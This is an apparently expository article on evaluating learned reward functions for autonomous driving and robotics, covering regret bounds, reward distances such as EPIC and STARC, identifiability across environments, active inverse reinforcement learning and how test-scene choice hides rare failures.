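regret ≤ ‖w*‖ × √(1 − alignment²) × ‖d‖

In scene D the right-hand side is 2.24 × 0.32 × 5.59, or about 3.95, and the actual regret is 3.8. Alignment controls only the middle factor. It doesn't depend on the length of the true weights or limit the features, so either of the outer factors can make the regret arbitrarily large.

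If the true weights and the feature difference d both have limited length, high alignment guarantees low absolute regret. In Driver, with the four features that Bıyık defines, lane keeping and closeness lie between 0 and 1, heading lies between −1 and 1, and the speed feature stays between 0 and 1 if the car's speed stays between 0 and 2. Then ‖d‖ is at most √7, or about 2.65. With true weights of length one and an alignment of 0.98, the regret cannot exceed 0.53. In a scene where the best and worst options are only 0.5 apart, this bound doesn't rule out choosing the worst one.

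### How well do the shortcuts predict regret in practice?

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured how the quantities relate in randomly generated problems. They used a robot on Dubins paths, with a third feature for closeness to people; the Driver simulation; and a robot arm that serves drinks. The arm's eight features describe the choice of drink and how the arm moves over a plate and a stove.

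Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random vectors of weights between 0 and 1, picked users from among them, and treated all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights, instead of learning estimates. For each user and scene, they correlated alignment with relative reward across the estimates. They also correlated relative reward in one scene, treated as the training scene, with relative reward in others. They repeated the alignment experiment with 40 random seeds, which gave 1,000 combinations of user and scene. The table shows the mean correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman's depends only on the rankings.

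| | Dubins | Driver | Drink serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and relative reward: Pearson | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alignment and relative reward: Spearman | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training and test reward: Pearson | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Training and test reward: Spearman | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The relationship between alignment and reward varied widely around the averages. In Driver, the Pearson correlation between the two ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. The relationship was almost linear for some users and scenes, while for others nearly any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 produced near-optimal driving. For one Dubins user, alignments of about 0.95 corresponded to less than a quarter of the normalised reward.

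Driver's two training-to-test figures, 0.48 and 0.76, differ because estimates that did well in one scene mostly did well in another, but the size of the loss did not carry over. Easy scenes probably contribute to this. In two of the five Driver scenes that Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted, almost every estimate was near-optimal for four of the five users, so testing there could hardly distinguish good weights from bad. Training and test results agreed much better in drink serving, where their median Pearson correlation was 0.91, but the lowest value was −0.21.

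In 2020, Wilde and colleagues got a much more favourable result for testing by reward. They used one Driver scene for training and made five test scenes by changing the other car's initial state. They drew 40 random users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. The error in path cost during training had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in the test scenes, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. In an extended Driver with more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

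Both studies find that weights are a poor guide to driving. Their results differ on whether one scene predicts another (0.92 against 0.48), and several differences in their designs could explain this.

- **The scenes.** The 2020 test scenes were all variations on the training scene. The 2022 scenes were generated at random, so they had more room to differ.
- **The weights.** In 2020 the weights could be negative, and Wilde and colleagues note that a simulated user might then want the car *not* to follow the road. An estimate with the wrong sign on heading will drive badly in any scene, which pushes the correlation up. With all weights positive, as in 2022, no estimate has a wrong sign, and what remains are finer trade-offs that depend more on the scene.
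- **The averaging.** The 2022 figures are means of correlations computed separately for each user. The 2020 study gives a single correlation per simulation. If it pooled the 40 users, some of the 0.92 reflects users who are hard to satisfy in training and test alike.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. But a learner that has asked a few sensible questions will usually have the signs of the weights right, and the car will meet scenes that differ in more than one vehicle's starting position. So the lower figure is probably more realistic for judging a finished reward function.

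Even the 2020 study found a case where testing by reward fails. In its third task, a mobile robot moved through a building with 18 marked areas, each with its own weight for driving through it. Training and test scenes had different start and goal points, and neither path error nor weight error in training correlated with the test error. Most of these features are local, so training on one route gives little information about the weights of areas the robot never had reason to enter.

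One result did favour comparing weights. In Driver, estimates with an alignment above about 0.98 had no test error. But the two Dubins estimates also had an alignment of 0.98, and each lost reward in at least one scene. The alignment needed depends on the problem, and finding it requires planning with the weights, which comparing them was supposed to avoid.

Robotics papers now often report both alignment and regret. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) calls them complementary, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) gives both for a study with 101 participants. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) acknowledges the drawbacks of alignment but rejects regret because its subject is learning a reward, not optimising one. Besides alignment, it reports how much probability the learned model gives to choices held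 back from training. That is reasonable for predicting what people will choose, but a car's learned reward exists to select trajectories, so the quality of the selected trajectory is hard to leave out.

### Can a better distance replace planning?

Alignment also requires weights with a fixed meaning, but two neural networks can compute the same reward with completely different weights. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, have therefore developed distances that compare the rewards directly, without planning. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

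EPIC looks at single steps, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. It first removes differences that cannot affect the best behaviour. For example, an engineer might add a bonus for getting closer to the motorway exit and deduct it again when the car moves away. This is potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. EPIC replaces each reward R with

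C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. The added terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1. For a weighted sum of features, ρ is a kind of corrected alignment that accounts for how much the features vary, and vary together, in the sampled steps, so the choice of units no longer matters.

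The distance comes with a bound on regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how much more often the optimal policies take any given step than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds even if the environment's dynamics change, which makes it attractive for deployment. Its numerical value is rarely useful, since K can be as high as 50,000 with 100 states, 5 actions and uniform coverage. But the bound does establish that, with adequate coverage, regret goes to zero as the distance does.

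In tests on a simulated maze, EPIC distance separated good rewards from bad ones. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 led to near-expert behaviour, even after the experimenters had moved a wall. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to poor behaviour in both mazes. But the distance depends on which steps are sampled. The experimenters also built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except that it is larger near a spot agents rarely visit. Over an expert's steps, its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the experimenters measured it over a mixture of expert and random steps. Choosing the steps for EPIC therefore takes as much care as choosing the test scenes for regret.

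*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes EPIC's bound for comparing the loss with the size of the reward function rather than with the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward function can contain large numbers even if the agent's actions barely affect its total reward. STARC distances also account for the environment's dynamics. If an action can lead to several next states, only the average reward over them matters, so STARC removes the remaining differences along with any shaping. It then scales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

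The guarantee includes both an upper and a lower bound. If one policy scores at least as high as another under the learned reward, switching to it loses some amount of true reward. That loss, divided by the range in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some such pair, it is also at least another constant times that distance. Range-normalised regret uses the same denominator, but the lower bound applies to the worst pair of policies, which need not include the one the car uses. In scene A, the reward with k = 5 ranks stopping above overtaking, while the passenger prefers overtaking to stopping. The STARC distance is therefore above zero, even though the car correctly follows and has no regret.

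In 49,152 comparisons on small random problems, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distance is harder to estimate in larger problems. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, while the estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked all the rewards correctly.

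The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for offline evaluation when the true rewards are available. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) find EPIC unreliable when the data contain only a small part of the possible steps. They also note that STARC can take about as much computation as the planning it is meant to avoid. They propose a variant of EPIC that handles sparse data better.

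EPIC remains the common choice. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to score rewards computed from images, and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a simplified form that compares rewards for states only. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both EPIC and the performance of the resulting policies, which is sensible given a negative result in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026). In that study, language models wrote and revised reward functions for simulated robots. The EPIC distance to each task's reference reward had almost no relation to the trained robot's score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another.

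This doesn't refute the maze results. The rewards the language models wrote were all fairly close to the reference, at average distances between about 0.2 and 0.45, whereas the maze rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The robots also learned by a deliberately modest method, so a less accurate reward could perform better if it was easier to learn from. EPIC seems useful for distinguishing a good reward from a terrible one, but much less useful for ranking several decent ones.

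These distances are also less useful for a car with a fast planner. They remove the need to train a policy for every reward function, which can take hours, but He and Dragan's planner works in seconds. Every one of these distances compares the learned reward with the true one, so an experimenter who can compute them already has everything needed to compute the regret.

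## When does a learned reward carry over to new environments?

In the four scenes, every learned k between 1.6 and 6 gives zero regret, although the passenger's true k is 2. Tests on those scenes alone would therefore not reveal that a learned k of 1.7 gives positive regret in a fifth scene.

| Scene | Overtake | Follow | True reward (overtake, follow, stop) | Reward with k = 1.7 | Absolute regret |
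|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (10, 2.65) | (6, 0.5) | 4.7, **5**, 0 | **5.5**, 5.15, 0 | 0.3 |

The car overtakes, and the passenger loses 0.3. The two options score equally in scene E when k is 1.86, so any k between 1.6 and 1.86 passes the first four scenes but fails it.

More demonstrations in the first four scenes would not have narrowed the interval for k. A passenger who always picks the best option follows in A, which shows that k is above 1.6, and follows instead of stopping in C, which shows that k is below 6. The choices in B and D don't narrow this interval further, and repeating any of the four choices adds no new information.

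Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. They note that most learning methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and plan as if it were true. They propose instead to choose the behaviour whose largest possible regret over the set is smallest. In scene E, if k is known only to lie between 1.6 and 6, the largest possible regret is 8.9 for overtaking, 5.76 for stopping and 0.56 for following. The car therefore chooses following, which is the right choice. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst case, here 0.56, the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. If it is too large, the car needs more evidence, because no other choice has a better guarantee. Their algorithm only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, so it does not yet apply this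 rule to planning.

### What a set of environments can reveal

The interval from 1.6 to 6 arises because a choice gives only an inequality. If the passenger prefers a trajectory with features φ₁ to one with features φ₂, then w* · (φ₁ − φ₂) is at least zero, but its exact value remains unknown.

The gap is worse when the feature differences have no component in some direction. Suppose the reward has a third feature, closeness to traffic cones, and scenes A to E contain no cones. Every trajectory in those scenes then scores zero on that feature, so its weight could be −100 or +100 without changing any of the choices.

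In general, demonstrations in an environment can reveal the reward weights only along directions spanned by the feature differences between its available trajectories. A direction orthogonal to all of these differences is hidden, because shifting the weights along it adds the same amount to every trajectory's reward. With several environments, a direction stays hidden only if it is hidden in all of them. A hidden direction can involve more than one feature. For example, if cones always stood right beside parked cars, so that the two closeness features were equal, demonstrations could reveal only the sum of the two features' weights.

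An error in the learned reward causes no regret in environments where it doesn't affect how the car drives. For example, an error in how the reward treats traffic cones causes no regret on roads without cones, but it can cause regret on the first road that has them.

A passenger who makes mistakes can close the first gap, because how often they choose each option shows how much better one is than another. A perfect passenger's choices show only which is better. Suppose the passenger picks each option with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the learner knows how noisy these choices are. In scene A, the passenger overtakes 26.8% of the time, follows 72.7% and stops 0.5%. The logarithm of the ratio between following and overtaking equals the difference in their rewards, which is 1, so −4 + 2.5k = 1 and k is exactly 2. After 100 such choices, the standard error of k would be about 0.09.

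Most of the theory assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by a coefficient λ, for keeping actions unpredictable. This is called entropy regularisation. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it is a strong one to make about people.

### One environment leaves a family of rewards

The theory also covers a step-by-step model of driving, in which an environment's dynamics give the probability of each next state for each state and action. The reward can be any number for each state and action, rather than a weighted sum of a few features, so it can vary in ways that even unlimited demonstrations don't reveal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the true reward is unidentifiable in a single fixed environment, but that a learner who can choose the dynamics freely can reconstruct it as fully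 as theory allows, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what one environment leaves open. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that state s′ follows. For any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

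makes the observed policy optimal, and no other rewards do. The learner can choose v freely, one number per state. Counting shows why. With n states and m actions there are nm unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(m − 1) numbers.

The learner can't separate the reward for an action from the reward for where it leads. Suppose a driver in the right lane gets a reward of −1 for steering left and a reward of 10 for reaching the left lane one step later, with a discount γ of 0.9. On a dry road steering always works, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A learned reward that gives 8 for steering and nothing for being in the left lane fits this driver perfectly. On ice, steering succeeds only 5% of the time, so its true value is −1 + 0.05 × 9 = −0.55, and the driver would stay in the right lane. A car using the learned reward would still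 steer left, because it gets 8 for steering whether or not it reaches the left lane.

EPIC cancels potential shaping, which is harmless in every environment as long as the bonus depends on the state the car actually reaches. If the learned reward depends only on the state and action, the bonus has the dry road's dynamics built into it, so the shaping is harmless only on dry roads.

An expert's behaviour in a second environment is also consistent with a family of rewards, and the true reward belongs to both families. Cao and colleagues proved that two different discount rates, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can narrow the overlap to a single reward plus an arbitrary constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for whether two environments differ enough. The test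 places the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side for each action a, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown values, n for each environment, and one always stays free because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, as required.

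Traffic doesn't meet this condition. Rolland and colleagues also proved that if part of the state evolves regardless of what the agent does, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Weather evolves this way, as do the constant-speed cars in He and Dragan's merging task. But much of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, wrongly including a bonus for sunshine in the reward doesn't change the driving, because the car can't affect the weather.

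Even when two experts' behaviour does not identify the reward, every reward that fits both experts may still produce optimal behaviour in a third environment. This happens exactly when observing an expert in the third environment would not narrow the set of rewards any further. Scene E fails this test, since the passenger's choice there would rule out every value from 1.6 to 1.86. In a 400-state grid world with random wind, the reward was never identifiable. However, after experts had acted under four different wind distributions, observing more experts added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward gave optimal behaviour under a wind distribution it had not been learned from.

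A reward is also easier to identify when its features are known. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, observing two experts was far from enough to identify an unrestricted reward (the rank was 552, and identification required 799). When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, it became exactly identifiable. A driving reward with four or six known features has the same advantage, provided they are the right features.

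### Why finite data needs more than two different environments

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition can't determine whether a reward learned from one car in one city would work for another car in another city. The condition assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly, but a real learner has only a limited number of drives to learn from.

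The counterexample has two states and two actions. The expert earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Suppose the learner recovers the exact opposite of the true reward. Acting at random is optimal under either reward in the first environment, where actions have no effect, and nearly optimal in the second, where they have almost none. Both experts therefore look optimal, or nearly so, under the wrong reward, even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, using the learned reward loses about 4.81, compared with a total of 10 for earning 1 at every step. Driving data from two different traffic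 jams would have a similar problem, because a driver can't do much in either.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has its own space of hidden directions. Two such spaces always share the constant reward, and the second principal angle θ is the smallest angle between them once that shared direction is set aside. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment

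regret ≤ ε / (c × sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. The rank condition only says that θ isn't zero. The bound is about 820 times larger at 2° than at 60°, which is why almost identical environments are useless in practice.

A reward learned from one expert still carries over to environments whose hidden directions are close to those of the training environment. A designer with only one training environment therefore wants the test environment to resemble it. If there are two, the designer wants them to differ from each other.

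The bounds are far too loose to certify a car. For the usual entropy bonus, five actions and a discount of 0.9, one factor in 1/c is 5¹², or about 244 million. In a grid world, however, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found an effect in the expected direction. They learned a reward from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested it in a south wind and with the controls shifted. When the wind was stronger, the two training environments differed more and the reward carried over better.

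In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider transfer from one source environment to one known target, such as from a test track to city streets. The obvious method learns the reward on the track, then treats it as exact when planning for the city, so errors in the reward carry into the plan. Their coupled method solves for both environments together, which cancels the first-order effect of one source of error in the track estimate. They confirmed the advantage in a sepsis treatment simulator, not in driving.

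This method needs data from the target city, and its track data must cover the states and actions that good city driving would involve. Hao and colleagues also have to pick one reward from the family, which they do by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that this choice cannot be checked with any amount of track data.

### Choosing environments for what they reveal

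Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert gives demonstrations. The learner has a finite set of environments with the same reward but different dynamics or starting states. In each round it picks one, and the expert supplies a batch of trajectories there. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The aim is to minimise the worst-case suboptimality,

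max over environments of [best achievable value − value of the policy that is best under the learned reward]

with both values under the true reward. Apart from the entropy bonus, this is the largest absolute regret in the set.

The method uses the curvature of the optimal value function to measure both how much demonstrations in an environment reveal about the reward weights and how much regret an error in those weights causes there. Let V*(w) be the best value achievable in an environment under weights w. Like the maximum in the regret formula, it is convex in w. Its slope gives the features that the best policy collects, so its curvature gives how fast behaviour changes as the weights change. If the curvature is zero along some direction, changing the weights in that direction does not change the expert's behaviour. Demonstrations then contain no information about that direction, and an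 error in it causes no regret in that environment.

For the noisy passenger with k = 2, the curvature with respect to k is simply the variance of closeness over the passenger's choices.

| Scene | Chance of overtaking | Curvature in k |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 1.23 |
| B | 98% | 0.00003 |
| C | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| D | 2% | 0.33 |
| E | 42% | 1.13 |

Scene B provides no information about k because overtaking and following are equally close to the other car. Scenes A and E are the most informative because the passenger often chooses each option and the two options differ in closeness. Scene D caused the largest regret for a car with k = 1, but it is less informative because a passenger with k = 2 almost always makes the same choice there.

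An environment's information gain is the largest ratio, over all directions, of its own curvature to the total curvature from the learner's rounds so far. With one unknown weight, there is only one ratio. After one visit to each of A to D, the total is 1.64, so E has a gain of 0.69 and C has a gain of 0.05. Villin and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the regret in an environment is at most its gain times the squared uncertainty of the estimate. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee and is also the best one to visit next.

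The curvature depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the algorithm has two phases. It first cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the weights is reliable. It then uses that estimate to compute each environment's gain and always visits the environment with the highest gain.

After n rounds of m trajectories each, the bound on regret for every environment in the set shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm), ignoring logarithms, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves it. This holds if the batches aren't too large and the warm-up takes at most half the rounds. The rate depends on the number of directions the set can reveal, not the number of environments. If a learner keeps cycling through the environments, Villin and colleagues can guarantee only a bound that grows with the number of environments, because the learner keeps returning to redundant ones.

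The fast rate comes from the noise, which makes the expert's behaviour change smoothly with the weights. Regret then grows with the square of the weight error, and the weight error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. If the planner always picks the top-scoring trajectory, regret can jump instead, and Villin and colleagues say their framework does not cover deterministic experts. The rate may therefore not hold for a car like He and Dragan's.

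For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term, proportional to the new environment's curvature along the directions that none of the available environments reveal. More data from the available environments does not reduce this term. In the cone example, another thousand drives on roads without cones would make the estimate of k more precise but leave the learned weight on cones unchanged, because improving that weight requires drives on a road with cones.

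Villin and colleagues tested each method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments, then measured its worst-case suboptimality over 1,000 unseen dynamics. In the "uniform" training sets, rewards carried over poorly between any two environments. In the "arbitrary" sets, some environments were closely related and others were unlike the rest.

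| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase algorithm | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When all the environments were different, going from one environment to ten cut regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them carefully reduced it only a little further. Selection mattered more in the arbitrary sets, where cycling through the environments wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment did worse on unseen dynamics than copying the expert's actions, which casts some doubt on the claim that rewards carry over better than behaviour.

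The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. In practice nobody can compute how long it should last, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations.

In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes of 49 cells each, active selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case suboptimality that cycling reached with 100. This comparison covered only the training mazes. The algorithm often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In these, the expert moved at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same to it.

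These are small tabular problems in which a computer can list every state, and none involves driving. Merging scenes fit the framework in principle, since environments may differ in their starting states, but applying it to them would require estimating the curvature for continuous trajectories. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) covers larger problems, with simulated robots and continuous control. It describes reward transfer as unreliable for unseen combinations of dynamics and goals. Its method trains a neural network to represent dynamics and goals separately, and transferred better than earlier methods with limited supervision from the target task.

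### When accurate predictions still lead to high regret

Researchers often evaluate a learned reward by how well it predicts judgements they held back from training. This test of generalisation can miss errors that affect a planner's decisions.

Let e(ξ) be the learned reward of a trajectory ξ minus its true reward. The learned reward rates the driven trajectory at least as high as the truly best one, so

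regret ≤ |e(best)| + |e(driven)|

If the learned reward's error is small for every trajectory, the regret must be small. But a test set measures only the average error over the sampled trajectories. If the average error is ε and the trajectory the car drives makes up a share q of the sample, the error on that trajectory can be as large as ε/q. For example, with an average error of 0.01, the error on a trajectory that appears once in 10,000 samples can be as large as 100. The average error therefore guarantees low regret only when it is tiny compared with the shares of the data made up by the best trajectory and the one the planner will pick.

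The planner makes this worse because it searches for high learned reward, so it tends to find trajectories that the learned reward overrates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports a similar result for language models that generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. The bound on their regret grows with the reward model's largest error. More searching can also increase regret. In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), language models refined designs using an easy-to-compute but imperfect score, and going from one round of refinement to five raised the average regret from 0.602 to 0.742, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

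*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) compared policies trained on a learned reward with policies trained on the true reward in three simulated robot tasks. Each learned reward was trained on 52,326 pairs of trajectories labelled according to the known true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
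|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Each learned reward scored its own bad policy above the good one, so the optimiser did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, almost all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, and the two agree as long as the spoon stays in front. With this reward, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The environment had not changed, so planning alone took the robot outside the training data. A new road would give a car more ways to leave its training data.

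A high correlation does not guarantee low regret either. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) asks how much regret is possible when an evaluator with a given correlation with reality picks one of K options in each of many tasks, as a car does when it scores K candidate trajectories in every scene. Viola proves that a correlation of r guarantees nothing about regret unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. For a planner with 32 candidates, like the one Wu examined, a correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with choosing the worst candidate in every scene.

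That is a worst case over all conceivable errors. If the errors are random and small, Viola shows that the expected regret is much lower and roughly proportional to their square. But the errors in the feeding task were systematic, so it would be unwise to assume that errors will be random.

A better statistic weights each ranking mistake by the gap in true reward between the two options. For each option, Viola takes the largest such gap to any option that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over options and tasks. When the evaluator ranks a single option first in each task, the regret is at most K/2 times this average, where K is the number of options per task. In scene D with k = 1, the car wrongly ranks overtaking above following, a gap of 3.8. The average over the three options is then 2.53, and the bound is 3.8, which equals the regret. In scene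 C, the car wrongly ranks overtaking above stopping, and the bound is 2 although the regret is zero.

Conversely, a useless reward can have low regret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching a person who is still learning what they like and whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero. When the person faces the same options at every step, the observer can infer a reward function that rewards only the person's latest action and still have total regret at most 1 higher than the person's. Yet no method can guarantee that the average error in the inferred reward becomes small. A reward based only on the latest action works only while that action remains available and has the same consequences, and a new environment may change either.

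## Which environments should be tested, and what does the average hide?

The same learned reward can have a high or a low mean regret, depending on which environments the tester includes and how much each one counts. With k = 1, the car in the four-scene example has a range-normalised regret of 0.2 in scene A, 0 in B and C, and 0.76 in D. Counting the scenes equally gives a mean of 0.24. But suppose A, B, C and D make up 10%, 85%, 4% and 1% of the passenger's driving. The mean is then

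0.10 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.76 = 0.028

The frequency-weighted mean is the passenger's average loss per scene in the long run. The equal-weighted mean depends on which scenes are on the list, so it is mainly useful for comparing learned rewards on the same list. The worst case, 0.76, is the most the passenger can lose in any scene on the list, however rare.

Quantiles and tail averages fall between the mean and the worst case. The 95th percentile is the smallest value with at least 95% of scenes at or below it. The tail average, or CVaR (conditional value at risk), is the mean over the worst scenes that make up a chosen share of the total. For k = 1, the worst 5% of driving consists of all of D and part of A, so the tail average is (0.01 × 0.76 + 0.04 × 0.2) / 0.05, or 0.31. A car with k = 7, which wrongly stops in C, compares as follows.

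| Range-normalised regret | k = 1 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Mean, weighted by frequency | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 95th percentile, by frequency | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5%, by frequency | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Worst case | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The two cars are almost tied on the frequency-weighted mean, and the other measures give conflicting rankings. At the 95th percentile, k = 7 looks perfect because it fails in only 4% of scenes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a trajectory with a 0.1% chance of a collision whose cost is 225. Its expected cost is 0.225 and its worst case is 225, but every percentile up to the 99.9th is zero. The average over the worst 1% is 22.5.

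A tail average, taken over only the worst share τ of cases, gives a rare failure 1/τ times the weight it has in the mean, as long as such failures make up no more than τ of all cases. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) shows this for planner training. With τ = 5%, scene D counts 20 times as much as it does in the mean.

The scenes with the highest regret are not necessarily those with the worst outcomes. With k = 1, the car earns a true reward of 4 in both A and C, but the best available is 5 in A and 4 in C, so regret is 1 in A and 0 in C. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for investment portfolios, where the worst returns come when all assets do badly. Regret is the better measure for judging a learned reward, because better weights would not help where every option is bad. But it does not show how often unavoidable crashes happen, which passengers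 would still want to know.

### How many environments are enough?

Five hundred environments are usually plenty for estimating mean regret. If regret has a standard deviation of 0.2 across environments, the standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009.

Five hundred random environments are too few to find rare failures reliably. If the car fails in one environment in 1,000, the probability that the sample includes no failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Even if the sample does include one, a failure with the maximum regret of 1 adds only 0.002 to the mean, well below the standard error.

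A tester needs about 3,000 environments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. After 500 environments without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that failures occur in fewer than about 0.6% of environments.

Estimating how often the failure occurs takes many more. *Safe Start* (2026) gives the sample size needed to estimate a probability p to within a relative error ε, with confidence 1 − α:

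n = σ² / (ε² p² α)

For a yes-or-no event, σ² is p(1 − p). Estimating a frequency of 0.001 to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about two million environments. The formula is conservative because it assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. The usual normal approximation gives about 384,000 environments.

In a small simulation, a tester can sometimes test every environment instead of a sample. Scoring one learned reward in all of He and Dragan's roughly 91,000 deployment environments would take about half an hour at their planner's speed, even with three planning runs in each.

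Recorded drives are harder to obtain. *AlpaSafe* (2026) compares ways of choosing trajectories by their mean regret over 525 scenes, with three decisions in each. Decisions from the same scene tend to be similar, so *AlpaSafe* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole scenes 10,000 times. Treating the 1,575 decisions as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √3. But resampling can't reveal a type of failure that is missing from the 525 scenes. *AlpaSafe* describes its main comparison as exploratory because it adopted its selection rule after earlier analyses of the same scenes.

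### Do the test environments match the road?

Unrepresentative test scenes are not a serious problem if the tester knows how often each kind of scene occurs in deployment, because the tester can then multiply each regret by the scene's deployment frequency divided by its test frequency. If scenes A to D are tested equally often, B gets a factor of 3.4 and D a factor of 0.04, and the weighted mean is again 0.028.

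This correction fails if a scene occurs in deployment but never in the test, because there is no measured regret to multiply. Similarly, He and Dragan say their reward design method works best if the development environments include every scenario the car could meet in deployment, and that otherwise the car may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their experiment comes close to meeting this condition because its development and deployment scenes differ only in where the cars and cones start, so low regret in those scenes is not evidence of low regret at roundabouts.

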